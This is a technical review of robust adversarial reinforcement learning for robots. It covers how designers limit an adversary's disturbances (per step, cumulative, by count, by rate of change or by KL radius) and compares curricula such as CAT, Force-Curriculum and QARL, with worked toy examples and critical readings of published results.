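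Some recent weak results from adversarial training point to optimisation failure. *UACER* (2025) attributes convergence difficulties to simultaneous policy updates and adversarial disturbances. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to get past an obstacle that moved to block it. In new mazes, the robot trained in the standard way succeeded about a third as often as one whose adversary had gradually become stronger. Since both faced the same kind of test, impossible mazes alone cannot explain the standard robot's low success rate.

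In 2026, So and colleagues found a more mixed result. Their version of robust adversarial training let the adversary choose only the conditions at the start of each episode. They compared it with several other methods, including domain randomisation, which trains on conditions drawn at random. They counted a condition as easy if domain randomisation had solved it in at least one run, and as hard if only other methods had. In three of five environments, adversarial training solved the second-largest share of the hard conditions, but it consistently failed on more of the easy ones than any other method.

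These policies clearly still learned, since they could handle conditions that random training missed. Unstable training caused the losses on easy conditions, according to So and colleagues. Impossible conditions may also have contributed, because the adversary was free to choose them, and an episode spent on one gave the policy no practice on conditions it could solve.

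## Limits on the size, total and timing of disturbances

A designer can keep the adversary from making the task impossible by setting a hard limit, which is an inequality that every disturbance must satisfy. The adversary can still choose any disturbance within the limit, so how well the limit prevents over-conservative policies depends on the worst disturbances it allows.

### Strength at each step

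The usual limit caps the size of each disturbance:

‖wₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step t.

Here wₜ is the disturbance at step t, and the bars stand for a norm, a measure of its size. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this limit to false observations and altered actions, so each altered value must lie within ε of the true one.

When a disturbance has several components, the choice of norm affects how large they can be together. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, so a larger change to one component leaves less room for changes to the others. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest component, so all of them may reach ε at once. Hopper's policy observes 11 numbers, so a limit of ε in the L∞ norm permits a false observation √11, or about 3.3, times as far from the truth as the same limit in the L2 norm.

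If the only limit is on each step, the adversary may use its full strength at every step and reverse direction between steps. Liang and colleagues give the example of a wind that blows hard to the southeast and a moment later to the northwest, and warn that guarding against such disturbances can make a policy too conservative. In the 20-step walk, an adversary that may raise the chance of a fall from 0.02 to 0.1 does so at all 20 steps, and the robot finishes only 12% of the time.

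Designers often set ε to a fraction of the machine's strength or reuse a value from earlier work. Liang and colleagues used the customary ε for each simulated robot. Customary values make results easier to compare, but they are not based on the forces a particular machine will meet.

### Body parts and channels

The designer can also give each channel i its own limit,

|wₜ,ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ,

and set εᵢ to zero for the channels the adversary may not touch. Pinto and colleagues did this when they let Hopper's adversary push only the foot. The adversary can still use its full strength on the permitted channels at every step, and one channel may be enough to make the task impossible. A robot that can get no grip with its only foot cannot hop, however free its other joints are.

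Choosing which channels the adversary can disturb requires knowledge of the machine's likely faults, and the protagonist gets no practice against disturbances in other channels. Real faults may also occur at the same time, so Liang and colleagues trained one adversary that could alter both observations and actions.

A limit can also cap the total disturbance across channels without singling any of them out. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, describe the uncertain transitions by vectors with S components each. No component may deviate by more than τ, and the deviations of one vector may add up to no more than √S · τ. With 100 components, the adversary can push only ten of them to the limit, or all of them a tenth of the way. The central limit theorem motivates the square root, because independent errors partly cancel and their net effect grows with √S rather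 than S.

### A total for the episode

With a cumulative budget, strength spent at one step is no longer available at the others. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the combined L2 size of all the disturbances in an episode:

√(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + ‖w₃‖² + …) ≤ B.

Their adversary falsifies observations but does not directly change the true state. It may spend all of B at one moment, for example when the ball in the video game Pong is about to reach the paddle, or spread it over many steps. If it spreads B equally over 20 steps, each disturbance can have size B/√20, or about 0.22B, and the sizes add up to about 4.5B. A budget of this form therefore allows more total disturbance when the adversary spreads it over more steps. A limit on the plain sum of the sizes would allow the same total however the adversary spread it.

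Kumar and colleagues used the budget to prove a guarantee about a finished policy. Their method adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to everything the policy observes. They proved that the worst case for the guarantee is an adversary that spends its whole budget on one component of the first observation. Suppose the noisy policy reaches a chosen return with probability p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches that return with probability at least

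Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 95% and B equals σ, the guarantee is 74%. More noise makes B/σ smaller, but it also makes the task harder, which lowers p.

In 2021 experiments on four simple games and control tasks, the guaranteed average return in Pong and a pole-balancing task was higher than the return undefended policies actually got under a practical attack. The guarantee can hold even if some actions change under attack. Earlier methods checked actions step by step, and a single failed check could leave them with no useful guarantee for the episode.

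One can also use the formula to set B by fixing the lowest acceptable probability and solving for the largest budget that meets it. This is the budget the policy can provably withstand, which may be far from what it will face. A small, persistent disturbance quickly exceeds such a budget. At a size of 0.1σ per step, 1,000 steps give B = 3.2σ, and the guarantee drops from 95% to about 6%.

### The number of disturbances

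When disturbances are severe but rare, the natural limit is a cap on their number. In the model of Mannor and colleagues, the transitions and rewards may differ from their nominal values at no more than D steps. The adversary can choose the most damaging steps and, at each one, any values in the uncertainty set.

In the 20-step walk, the chance of finishing with D disturbed steps is 0.9ᴰ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᴰ.

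| Steps the adversary may disturb | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 (no cap) | 12% |

Limiting strength alone could also bring the figure back to 61%, but only by lowering the highest permitted chance of a fall from 10% to 2.4% per step. The protagonist would then never practise against a serious disturbance, whereas with the cap it still faces one at full strength.

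The cap can also change which route the policy takes. In the 20-step version of the ledge, the true chance of a push was about 0.26% per step, and the adversary could raise it to 1%, which made the detour the minimax choice. If the adversary can do this at only four steps, the chance of a push during the crossing is 7.8% and the ledge is worth 5.8. The policy takes the ledge whenever the cap is below 14 steps.

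To compute the best policy, Mannor and colleagues add the number of remaining disturbances, d, to the state and work backwards from the end of the episode. With the rewards left out for brevity, the value of state s at step t is

vₜ(s, d) = max over a of min { E₀[vₜ₊₁(s′, d)], min over P in Uₛ of E_P[vₜ₊₁(s′, d − 1)] }.

The adversary compares leaving the dynamics nominal and keeping its allowance (E₀) with disturbing them and having one fewer disturbance left (E_P). Once it has no disturbances left (d = 0), only the nominal option remains, and the protagonist acts as if no more disturbances can occur. The policy therefore doesn't guard against a disturbance beyond the number the designer planned for.

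This calculation assumes that the protagonist notices each disturbance after it happens. A helicopter's controller can detect a storm, as Mannor and colleagues point out, but it may not detect a slightly worn bearing. They also studied a version in which the adversary fixes the disturbed states in advance and the protagonist never learns which they are. That problem is NP-hard in general, but tractable if only the rewards are uncertain and the policy may randomise. For deterministic policies, *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) shows that the problem is NP-hard even with two stages and an adversary that can change only one reward of its choice.

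D can come from the earlier bound on the number of independent deviations, which allowed four bad steps in the 20-step walk. Whole-number counts make little sense when small deviations happen all the time, so Mannor and colleagues also let a deviation use up a fraction of a unit. A deviation half the largest permitted size then uses up half a unit, and the same bound holds with the average amount of deviation in place of the average number.

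### The speed of change

Wind, wear and sensor drift usually persist from one moment to the next. Liang and colleagues model this with a second limit alongside ε:

‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

They set ε̄ to about a fifth of ε. An adversary that starts from zero then needs about five steps to reach full strength, and about ten to fully reverse a full-strength disturbance. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the limit has no effect, because two disturbances of size at most ε cannot differ by more than 2ε.

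A limit on the rate of change rules out rapid reversals, but it allows a sustained disturbance in one direction. Suppose the adversary in the 20-step walk can raise the chance of a fall by at most 0.016 per step, from 0.02 up to a maximum of 0.1. The chance reaches 0.1 at the fifth step and stays there. The robot finishes 14% of the time, barely more than the 12% without the limit.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that disturbances with a limit on how fast they can change could do more harm in practice than those without one. They tested policies for five simulated robots, training a new adversary from scratch against each finished policy. One strong earlier method produced policies that kept their balance under ordinary attacks but tended to topple to one side under rate-limited ones. Relaxing the limit weakened the attack on these policies.

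In theory, an adversary under a tighter limit cannot do more harm than one under a looser limit, because the looser limit allows all the same disturbances. The likely explanation, which Liang and colleagues also give, is that the tighter limit left fewer disturbances to search through, so the adversary found the harmful ones more easily. A policy's good scores against a loosely limited adversary may therefore only mean that the adversary searched badly.

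Liang and colleagues' method keeps a growing collection of policies for both the agent and the adversary, and trains each new policy against a mixture of the opponent's earlier ones. Under rate-limited attacks on observations, its average return was 45% higher than the best alternative's. On the simulated humanoid, it led by 17% under ordinary attacks on actions and by 40% under rate-limited ones. Without attacks, its policies did about as well as the others, so the added protection did not make them noticeably over-conservative. The rate limit does not explain all of the improvement, since one of the alternatives had also trained against a rate-limited adversary.

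The same idea applies to the machine's physical properties. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary change parameters such as a pendulum's mass and length by at most L per step. If the mass can lie anywhere between 1 and 2 kilograms and L is 0.001, moving from one extreme to the other takes at least 1,000 steps. The current parameter values become part of the state, and repeatedly applying the worst-case value equation is guaranteed to converge to the right answer only if the protagonist can observe them. For cases where it cannot, one variant gives the protagonist its previous state and action, from which it can partly infer the values.

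A more recent version lets the limit itself grow. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, add a multiple α of the size of the last disturbance at each step:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖wₜ₋₁‖.

This represents an attack that builds up over time. But ε̄ never shrinks, so it eventually stops restricting anything. With ε = 1, a starting value of 0.2 and α = 0.1, an adversary that pushes as hard as it can passes the threshold of 2ε after about 21 steps. From then on it can reverse a full-strength disturbance in a single step, unless the designer resets the limit.

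Xu and colleagues studied tasks with a safety cost separate from the reward. In four tasks, their method cut that cost under attack by up to 190.77 times and raised the reward by up to 1.34 times. These are best cases, and a ratio of costs can be very large when the lower cost is close to zero. The method also estimates the worst safety cost directly and adds two constraints on the rewards, so the figures do not measure the effect of the limit alone.

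### Distance from the nominal model

When the uncertain element is a probability, designers often limit how far the adversary's model may be from the nominal one. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a push with nominal probability p, which the adversary changes to q, it is

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergence between q and p is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. The uncertainty set contains every model whose divergence is at most the radius δ. In the ledge example with p = 0.05, the adversary picks the highest q that the radius allows.

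| Radius δ | Highest chance of a push | Worst-case return of the ledge | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6.6 | Ledge |
| 0.01 | 8% | 5.7 | Ledge |
| 0.1 | 17% | 3.2 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 38% | −2.6 | Detour |
| 1 | 56% | −7.6 | Detour |
| 3.0 | 100% | −20 | Detour |

The policy switches to the detour when q reaches 1/7, at a radius of about 0.06. The adversary can make the push certain once the radius reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, because the formula reduces to ln(1/p) when q is 1. Increasing the radius further has no effect.

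Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, proved the general form of this result. Let p_min be the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. Once the radius is at least log(1/p_min), the adversary can always send the protagonist to the worst next state that has any chance of occurring. The value equation becomes

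Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over possible s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where Q(s, a) is the worst-case return after taking action a in state s. This is worst-path planning: the nominal probabilities no longer matter, only which outcomes are possible. Since the threshold grows with the logarithm, it is lower than it may seem. At a radius of 14, the adversary can make a one-in-a-million accident certain.

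An outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model keeps zero probability at any finite radius. If the designer's model of the ledge contains no pushes, the protagonist will never train against one. Distances based on optimal transport can allow outcomes that the nominal model rules out, because they measure how far the next state moves, for example in metres.

The effect of a KL radius also depends on whether it applies to the whole crossing or to each step. A radius of 0.06 for the whole crossing limits the chance of a push to just under 1/7. If the same radius applies separately at each of 20 steps, the adversary can raise the chance of a push during the crossing to about 51%, and the ledge is worth −6.3. To keep the switch at 1/7, the radius for each step would have to be about 0.003.

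### Choosing the value

The most direct approach is to record the disturbances the machine meets in ordinary use and set the limit at the largest. If the n measurements are independent and conditions do not change, the next disturbance has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding that limit. After 99 recorded gusts, the next gust has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, but there is about an even chance that at least one of the next hundred will.

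Limiting the size of each gust is not enough, because the adversary can still apply the largest gust at every step. The wind log used to set that limit can also supply others, such as the number of strong gusts per hour and the largest change between consecutive readings.

Logged transitions can also give a radius with a statistical guarantee. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard construction. For each state and action, the uncertainty set contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most

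√( (2/n) · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ) ).

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. n is the number of recorded transitions from that state and action, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability that the set does not contain the true model.

Sets of this kind can be far too large. Suppose a robot has crossed the ledge 100 times and met five pushes. With S = 2, A = 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.32, which lets the adversary raise the chance of a push from 5% to 21%, so the policy takes the detour. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% upper limit on that chance of about 10%, low enough for the policy to choose the ledge. With the general formula, the robot would need about 295 crossings at the same rate of pushes before the policy chose the ledge.

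The problem gets worse as the number of states grows, because of the factor 2^S. With 100 states, 10 actions and 1,000 observations of each state-action pair (a million transitions in all), the adversary can still move a fifth of the probability from good outcomes to bad ones. Petrik and Russell argue that the confidence region is larger than necessary because its guarantee covers every policy at once, although only one will be deployed. Their method starts with a few candidate value functions and builds a set that is safe for them. It then solves the robust problem, adds the resulting value function to the candidates and repeats until the guarantee holds for the policy it has found.

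Even a correctly sized confidence region covers only the error from limited data. The region shrinks towards zero as the log grows, and it offers no protection if the floor is replaced after the recording ends.

Without suitable data, designers can raise the limit in small steps until performance breaks down, then choose a value below that point. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) compares a robot's performance at several limits. Its method leaves the trained policy unchanged and, while the robot runs, plans ahead with a learned model, shifting each predicted state towards lower value by no more than a set radius. Trying a new radius therefore needs no retraining, whereas testing limits with a learned adversary normally requires a new training run for each one. In Hopper with a changed torso mass, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked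 well, and performance declined at 0.12.

A sweep measures how much disturbance the protagonist can tolerate, which may have little to do with how much it will face. In the ledge example, nominal return drops when the limit on push probability reaches 1/7. A designer who sets the limit just below that gets a policy that takes the ledge, even if pushes actually occur in 25% of crossings.

### When training and test limits differ

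A policy can benefit from training against disturbances much weaker than those in the test. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) compares training radii in a test where the transitions had shifted by 0.4. The average return was 0.037 with no robust training, 0.214 with a radius of 0.1 and 0.254 with a radius of 0.2. Larger radii gave returns between 0.254 and 0.262, too close to rank. A radius of 0.1 was therefore enough for about four-fifths of the improvement. Performance in the undisturbed environment declined as robustness increased.

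The useful range is higher in other tasks. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) measures the radius in total variation, the share of probability that the adversary may move. In a task with a pole, raising the training radius from 0.2 to 0.6 increased returns by 50% to 150% when the pole length changed and by 30% to 80% when the forces changed. The gains levelled off at a radius of about 0.4 to 0.6. On the ledge, a radius of 0.1 would be enough to make the robot take the detour. A radius that works in one task is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both use the same measure.

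The two kinds of error also lead to different losses. On the ledge, a limit that is too high loses at most 4 per episode, the difference between 8 and 4 when no pushes come. A limit that is too low loses 10 if half the crossings bring a push and 24 if all of them do. However, a limit that is too high can stop the robot from moving at all if the uncertainty set includes a rockfall.

The choice of limit can also wait until the protagonist is in use. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a small set of policies with different strengths, pick one at random for each episode, and raise the odds of picking those that have earned more reward.

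If H is the highest possible return, K the number of policies in the set and T the number of episodes, the expected average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most 2H√(K ln K / T). With five policies, the bound is 18% of H after 1,000 episodes and under 6% after 10,000. It holds even if the attacks keep changing, but the protagonist has to survive its mistakes to learn from them. If a single fall would destroy a robot, the disturbances still need a limit chosen in advance.

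## Raising the adversary's strength during training

The limit on an adversary can also change during training. Many designers start with a weak adversary and strengthen it as the protagonist improves, an approach called a curriculum. A protagonist learns to resist disturbances only if it already does the task well enough to succeed some of the time, so two training runs that end with the same adversary under the same limit can produce very different policies.

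### Why strong disturbances do more harm early on

In the 20-step walk, suppose the robot earns a reward only for finishing and an untrained robot has a 0.2 chance of falling at each step. Without an adversary, it finishes 1.2% of its walks, so about 29% of 30-episode updates include a finished walk. An adversary that adds 0.08 to the chance of falling at each step cuts the finishing rate to 0.14%, so only about 4% of updates include one.

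Once training has lowered the robot's own chance of falling to 0.02, the robot finishes 12% of its walks against the same adversary. About 98% of updates then include at least one finished walk, so the robot has plenty of experience to learn how to resist the adversary.

The adversary can outpace the protagonist when a system is hard to stabilise, because a powerful adversary is then easier to learn than a stable controller (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*). Adversarial methods often need an expert to tune the adversary so that it does not become too hard for the protagonist (Song and Schneider, 2022, *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*). A schedule that raises the adversary's strength during training can replace some of that tuning.

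### The fixed linear ramp

The simplest schedule raises the force limit in a straight line. Sheng and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT), in 2022. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, ran it for 200 iterations with the following rule for the share f of the maximum strength at iteration k:

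- f = 0 for k below 40,
- f = (k − 40)/120 for k from 40 to 160,
- f = 1 for k above 160.

CAT's adversary is a gradient-descent search rather than a neural network. At each step, it looks for the most harmful change to the protagonist's action within the current limit.

This kind of ramp depends only on the iteration number, regardless of the protagonist's progress. The disturbances begin at iteration 40 even if the protagonist has learned nothing by then, and a protagonist that learns the task in ten iterations spends the next thirty without any adversary. Reddi and colleagues based the start and end points partly on earlier experiments with hand-made schedules.

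An older method for image classifiers, from *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), has the same name but strengthens the attack only after accuracy on held-out images has failed to improve for ten passes through the training data. Before each increase, it restores the best weights found so far. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) applied similar ideas to control policies. Its method trains several policies at each level of attack strength, starts the next level from the best of them, and skips levels that the policy can already handle.

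The adversary can also train at full strength while the protagonist faces a weakened version of it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) does this with an adversary that falsifies observations. The adversary's network outputs a direction v(s) for the error, and the protagonist observes s + εₜv(s), where εₜ follows a schedule. The adversary always trains with the full ε, so it does not have to relearn its attacks at every level. An earlier implementation of the same method had no schedule, and the 2026 paper describes the schedule as important for the protagonist's convergence.

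### Raising the force only when performance allows

Reddi and colleagues also built a schedule that depends on the protagonist's return, which they call Force-Curriculum. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw several force limits from a probability distribution that starts out concentrated near zero.
2. For each limit f, run episodes in which the simulator clips every component of the adversary's force to the range from −f to f. Use them to update the adversary, then run more and update the protagonist.
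3. Measure the protagonist's average return against the adversary.
4. If the return is above a threshold ξ, shift the distribution towards full force. If it is below ξ, leave the distribution where it is or shift it back.

The threshold ξ was set low. In a task where Hopper has to hop forward, it was 5, and any return below that was taken as a sign of a catastrophically poor policy. The protagonist can therefore pass the gate by avoiding collapse, without having mastered the current level.

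A2P-SAC, a 2024 method that Schott and colleagues describe, strengthens the attacks while the agent performs well and weakens them when training becomes unstable.

### From random to deliberate disturbances

The main method of Reddi and colleagues, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), gives the adversary its full force from the start but makes it choose almost at random. As training goes on, the adversary's choices become more deliberate. To control this, QARL adds two terms to the minimax objective:

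max over μ [ min over ν of J(μ, ν) + βH(μ) − αH(ν) ].

H is the entropy of a policy, which measures how random its choices are. The adversary minimises the whole expression, so the term −αH(ν) rewards it for being random. The coefficient α, the adversary's temperature, determines how much harm the adversary will give up for more randomness. The protagonist has its own temperature, β.

At a fixed α, the adversary's best policy picks each disturbance w in state s with a probability proportional to

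exp(−J(s, w)/α),

where J(s, w) is the protagonist's expected return after that disturbance. At a very high temperature, the exponent is close to zero for every w, so all disturbances are about equally likely. Near zero, almost all the probability falls on the most harmful disturbance, and the game becomes ordinary minimax. Game theorists call the solution for two such players a quantal response equilibrium. It describes players with bounded rationality, who usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

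Suppose the adversary sends a gust from one of 20 directions at the robot on the ledge, and only one of those directions knocks it off. That gust lowers the return from 8 to −20, a difference of 28, so the adversary chooses it with probability e^(28/α) / (e^(28/α) + 19).

| Temperature α | Chance of a fall | Return on the ledge | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5% | 6.6 | Ledge |
| 100 | 6.5% | 6.2 | Ledge |
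| 10 | 46% | −5.0 | Detour |
| 5 | 93% | −18.2 | Detour |
| Near zero | 100% | −20 | Detour |

The better route changes at a temperature of about 24. Temperature has the same units as return, so a value that is high in one task may be low in another.

Even a random adversary can be harsh. If there were only two wind directions, random gusts would knock the robot off half the time, so it would take the detour from the start. Random forces on a robot's body usually do less harm, because they often point in harmless directions and partly cancel over time.

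QARL chooses the temperature automatically. It keeps a gamma distribution, which is a probability distribution over positive numbers, and moves it gradually towards zero. In the 2023 experiments, the distribution began with a mean of 0.05, and its target had a mean of 0.001. Each iteration has three stages:

1. Draw several temperatures from the current distribution.
2. Run episodes at each temperature to update the adversary, then run more to update the protagonist. Both networks receive the temperature as an input.
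3. Choose a new distribution p by solving

minimise KL(p ‖ p_target), subject to E[J(μ, ν)] ≥ ξ and KL(p ‖ p_old) ≤ ε.

The expectation is over temperatures drawn from p. Minimising the divergence from the target makes the adversary more rational, but the first constraint keeps the protagonist's expected return at or above ξ. The algorithm estimates that return by reweighting evaluation episodes run at temperatures from the old distribution.

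The second constraint limits how quickly the mean temperature can fall. With ε = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the first update can lower it from 0.050 to about 0.043. Reaching the target takes at least a dozen updates.

### The comparison on 15 tasks

Reddi and colleagues compared these methods on 15 tasks with robots and mechanical systems in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained with no adversary. RARL is the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues, with the adversary at full strength throughout. All results are averages over ten random starts.

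| Method | What the schedule changes | "Performance" against SAC | "Robustness" against SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Nothing | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| CAT | Force, by the clock | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force-Curriculum | Force, by performance | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Rationality, by performance | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The first column gives each finished policy's return against a new adversary that the team trained against it, not its nominal return. Averaging the percentage changes in the team's scores for the individual tasks confirms this. The averages are −5.6% for RARL, −17.9% for CAT, −14.7% for Force-Curriculum and about +7.6% for QARL. The QARL average is somewhat higher than the published figure.

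The second column is the average return over a range of changed masses and friction levels with no adversary acting, so a policy can do well in one column and badly in the other. For example, CAT's policies handled these changes better than SAC's but lost more of their return to a trained adversary.

QARL had the highest average robustness score, or tied for it, in 14 of the 15 tasks, and trailed CAT by one point in the other. The average gain of 48.7% exaggerates the typical gain, however, because averaging percentages gives great weight to tasks in which every method scores poorly. When Hopper only had to stand, for example, QARL averaged 12 and SAC 4, in a set of tasks where good scores often exceed 400. That difference counts as a 200% gain and contributes about 13 of the 48.7 percentage points. The median gain over the 15 tasks was about 26%.

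Gradually increasing the adversary's force brought no clear benefit in this comparison. Against a trained adversary, both force schedules did worse than RARL, which has no schedule, possibly because CAT's policies faced the full force for only the last 40 of 200 iterations, while RARL's faced it for all 200. Another method without a schedule, which adds noise to the network updates to escape poor solutions, improved robustness by 20.0%, more than either force schedule did.

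QARL's schedule showed its clearest advantage in a task with sparse rewards, swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. With no adversary at test time, QARL's policies scored 255, SAC's 186 and RARL's 49. The methods that schedule the adversary's force scored even lower, with CAT at 3 and Force-Curriculum at 1.

### Why scheduling force did worse

Reddi and colleagues attribute QARL's success to a smoother optimisation problem. Even with a low force limit, a fully rational adversary may switch to a completely different disturbance after a small change in the protagonist. At a high temperature, the adversary's probabilities change smoothly, which makes the game easier to solve with small updates.

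Under a force schedule, the protagonist first trains against weak, well-aimed pushes and meets strong ones only later. QARL applies strong pushes from the start, but most of them are badly aimed, so the protagonist can learn to recover from large forces before it faces the worst ones.

A poorly trained adversary could also explain Force-Curriculum's scores. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, its policies scored 476 against the trained adversary but only 63 with no adversary. An adversary can always apply almost no force, so the protagonist should not score much higher against a well-trained one than it does undisturbed.

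Force-Curriculum's poor result in the second column may come from the force limit that the protagonist receives as an input. If the team set this input to zero for the undisturbed tests, the policy was running at a setting last used early in training. The robustness tests also ran without an adversary, and Force-Curriculum scored 39 in the same task, compared with 442 for SAC. The poor result may therefore reflect a fault in this implementation more than a weakness of force schedules.

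This cannot explain everything, because in the standing task every method did far better with the adversary than without it. SAC, which receives no force limit, scored 248 with the adversary and 8 without it. Something was probably wrong with that test, or the new adversary had learned very poorly.

The comparison with CAT has a different weakness. CAT's adversary altered the protagonist's own actions during training, whereas the test adversary pushed on parts of the robot's body. CAT's policies had never been trained against such pushes, so their loss of 18.0% combines the effects of the schedule and of training on a different kind of disturbance.

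A further experiment kept QARL's temperature but replaced its automatic schedule with a linear one. Average robustness fell from 28 to 19 in the hopping task and from 260 to 233 in HalfCheetah, so the automatic schedule appears to help. But automatic QARL scored 43 in the hopping task in the main comparison. Either the two tests covered different conditions, or results vary between sets of runs by more than the difference between the schedules.

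QARL also needs tuning. In the pole-swinging task, average robustness was 184 with ε = 0.5 but zero with ε = 0.7 or 1.0, because larger steps changed the adversary too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt.

QARL's developers implemented and ran all the competing methods themselves, so the results show only that their version of a rationality schedule beat their versions of two force schedules. Testing whether rationality is generally the better quantity to schedule would require using the same adversary, the same disturbance channels and equally careful tuning for each schedule.

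### Wind in a maze

Reddi and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to reach a goal in a maze while an adversary controlled a sideways wind in one area. Training with RARL converged to a poor policy that did not solve the maze. With QARL, the robot learned to anchor itself to the ground with one leg and move forward with the others.

The team then tested the finished policies in winds from zero to four times the training force. At four times the force, QARL's policy still reached the goal and Force-Curriculum's sometimes did, while SAC, RARL, CAT and the noise-based method failed. Force-Curriculum therefore did better here than one would expect from its average over the 15 tasks. The test also shows that the limit in training need not match the strongest disturbance in use, at least when the protagonist finds a technique that works at both levels of force. Anchoring a leg is one, because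 it resists strong and weak winds in the same way.

### Schedules for legged robots and drones

Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues used QARL's temperature schedule to train a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree GO1, to get past a moving obstacle. The adversary controlled only the obstacle's sideways speed and earned reward by keeping the obstacle close to the robot.

In the test maze, a highly rational adversary controlled one obstacle, and two other obstacles were fixed in random places. Robots trained with the schedule had a success rate of 0.39, three times the 0.13 of robots trained with RARL. Robots trained with a fixed or randomly moving obstacle never succeeded. The published table puts percent signs after the success rates, so it is unclear whether the best robot succeeded in 39% of trials or only 0.39%.

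Recent work on humanoid robots often uses schedules without a learned adversary. *A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs* (2025) trains a humanoid to walk with extra robotic arms attached. Over 500 million simulation steps, the load on the arms grew in stages from almost nothing to between 19 and 30 kilograms. At the same time, the arms moved in four phases from close to the body to a forward reach, which shifted the centre of mass.

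*ADAPT* (2026) trains a humanoid in two stages. The robot first learns to walk with no disturbance, and then external forces act on selected parts of its body and gradually increase. The policy receives an estimate of the disturbance as an input in both stages. Rescaling each input to its typical range usually helps networks learn, but the typical disturbance is far smaller in the first stage than in the second, so *ADAPT* uses one fixed scaling for the disturbance inputs throughout.

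Strengthening the adversary also makes the protagonist's predictions of future return too optimistic. In many algorithms, these predictions come from a second network, the critic. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a paper on collision avoidance for drones, raises the adversary's strength by a fixed amount after a set number of episodes. At each level, it adjusts the critic so that the prediction errors have nearly the same distribution as at the previous level.

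*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) is the most direct recent test of a performance gate in robot control. Its policies first learned from recorded data and were then trained with disturbances that occurred with probability q. One version kept q fixed, another raised it linearly, and a third adjusted it according to the policy's performance. The linear version lost return under normal conditions. The adaptive version lost less and remained robust, which suggests that raising q on a preset schedule can itself cause over-conservatism if q rises too soon.

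Even in a well-controlled experiment, the gain from gradually strengthening the adversary may come only from the easy start. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) examines the same issue for methods that choose training terrain for five four-legged robots. Its benchmark gives every method the same network and learning algorithm, with five random starts per robot. Research on adversary schedules would benefit from a similar control, in which the protagonist trains undisturbed for a while and then meets the full-strength adversary at once. None of the methods in the 15-task comparison did this, so its results can't separate the benefit of a calm start from that of a gradual increase.

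### What a schedule cannot do

A schedule that gradually strengthens the adversary changes how training reaches the final game, but not the game itself. If the adversary makes the task impossible at full strength, the schedule only delays the collapse, as happened in the Hopper experiment of Dennis and colleagues. Even when the task stays possible, training at full strength favours the cautious minimax solution. In the ledge example, a protagonist that starts against a random adversary will first learn to take the ledge and later switch to the detour.

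A performance gate can prevent collapse by keeping the adversary below full strength. In the rockfall example, the detour is worth 4 − 10q when a rockfall has probability q. Suppose the gate raises the limit on q only while the robot's return is at least 2. The limit then stops at 0.2, and the robot keeps taking the detour. The threshold therefore limits the adversary's strength, but it is set in units of return.

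With a threshold of 0, the same gate fails. When the limit on q reaches 0.4, the robot starts to stay put and gets a return of 0. That return still meets the threshold, so the limit keeps rising to 1. A gate can prevent this only if its threshold is higher than the return for staying put.

If the threshold is too high, the adversary stays weak and the protagonist gains little robustness. In HalfCheetah, the average robustness of QARL's policies was 234 at a threshold of 5, 267 at 30 and 233 at 100.

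The designer still has to choose a maximum force. Reddi and colleagues used much smaller forces in tasks sensitive to disturbance, such as swinging up a two-part pendulum, because larger ones made the protagonist's policy collapse completely. Their limit was 0.0005 for the pendulum and 1.0 for Hopper.

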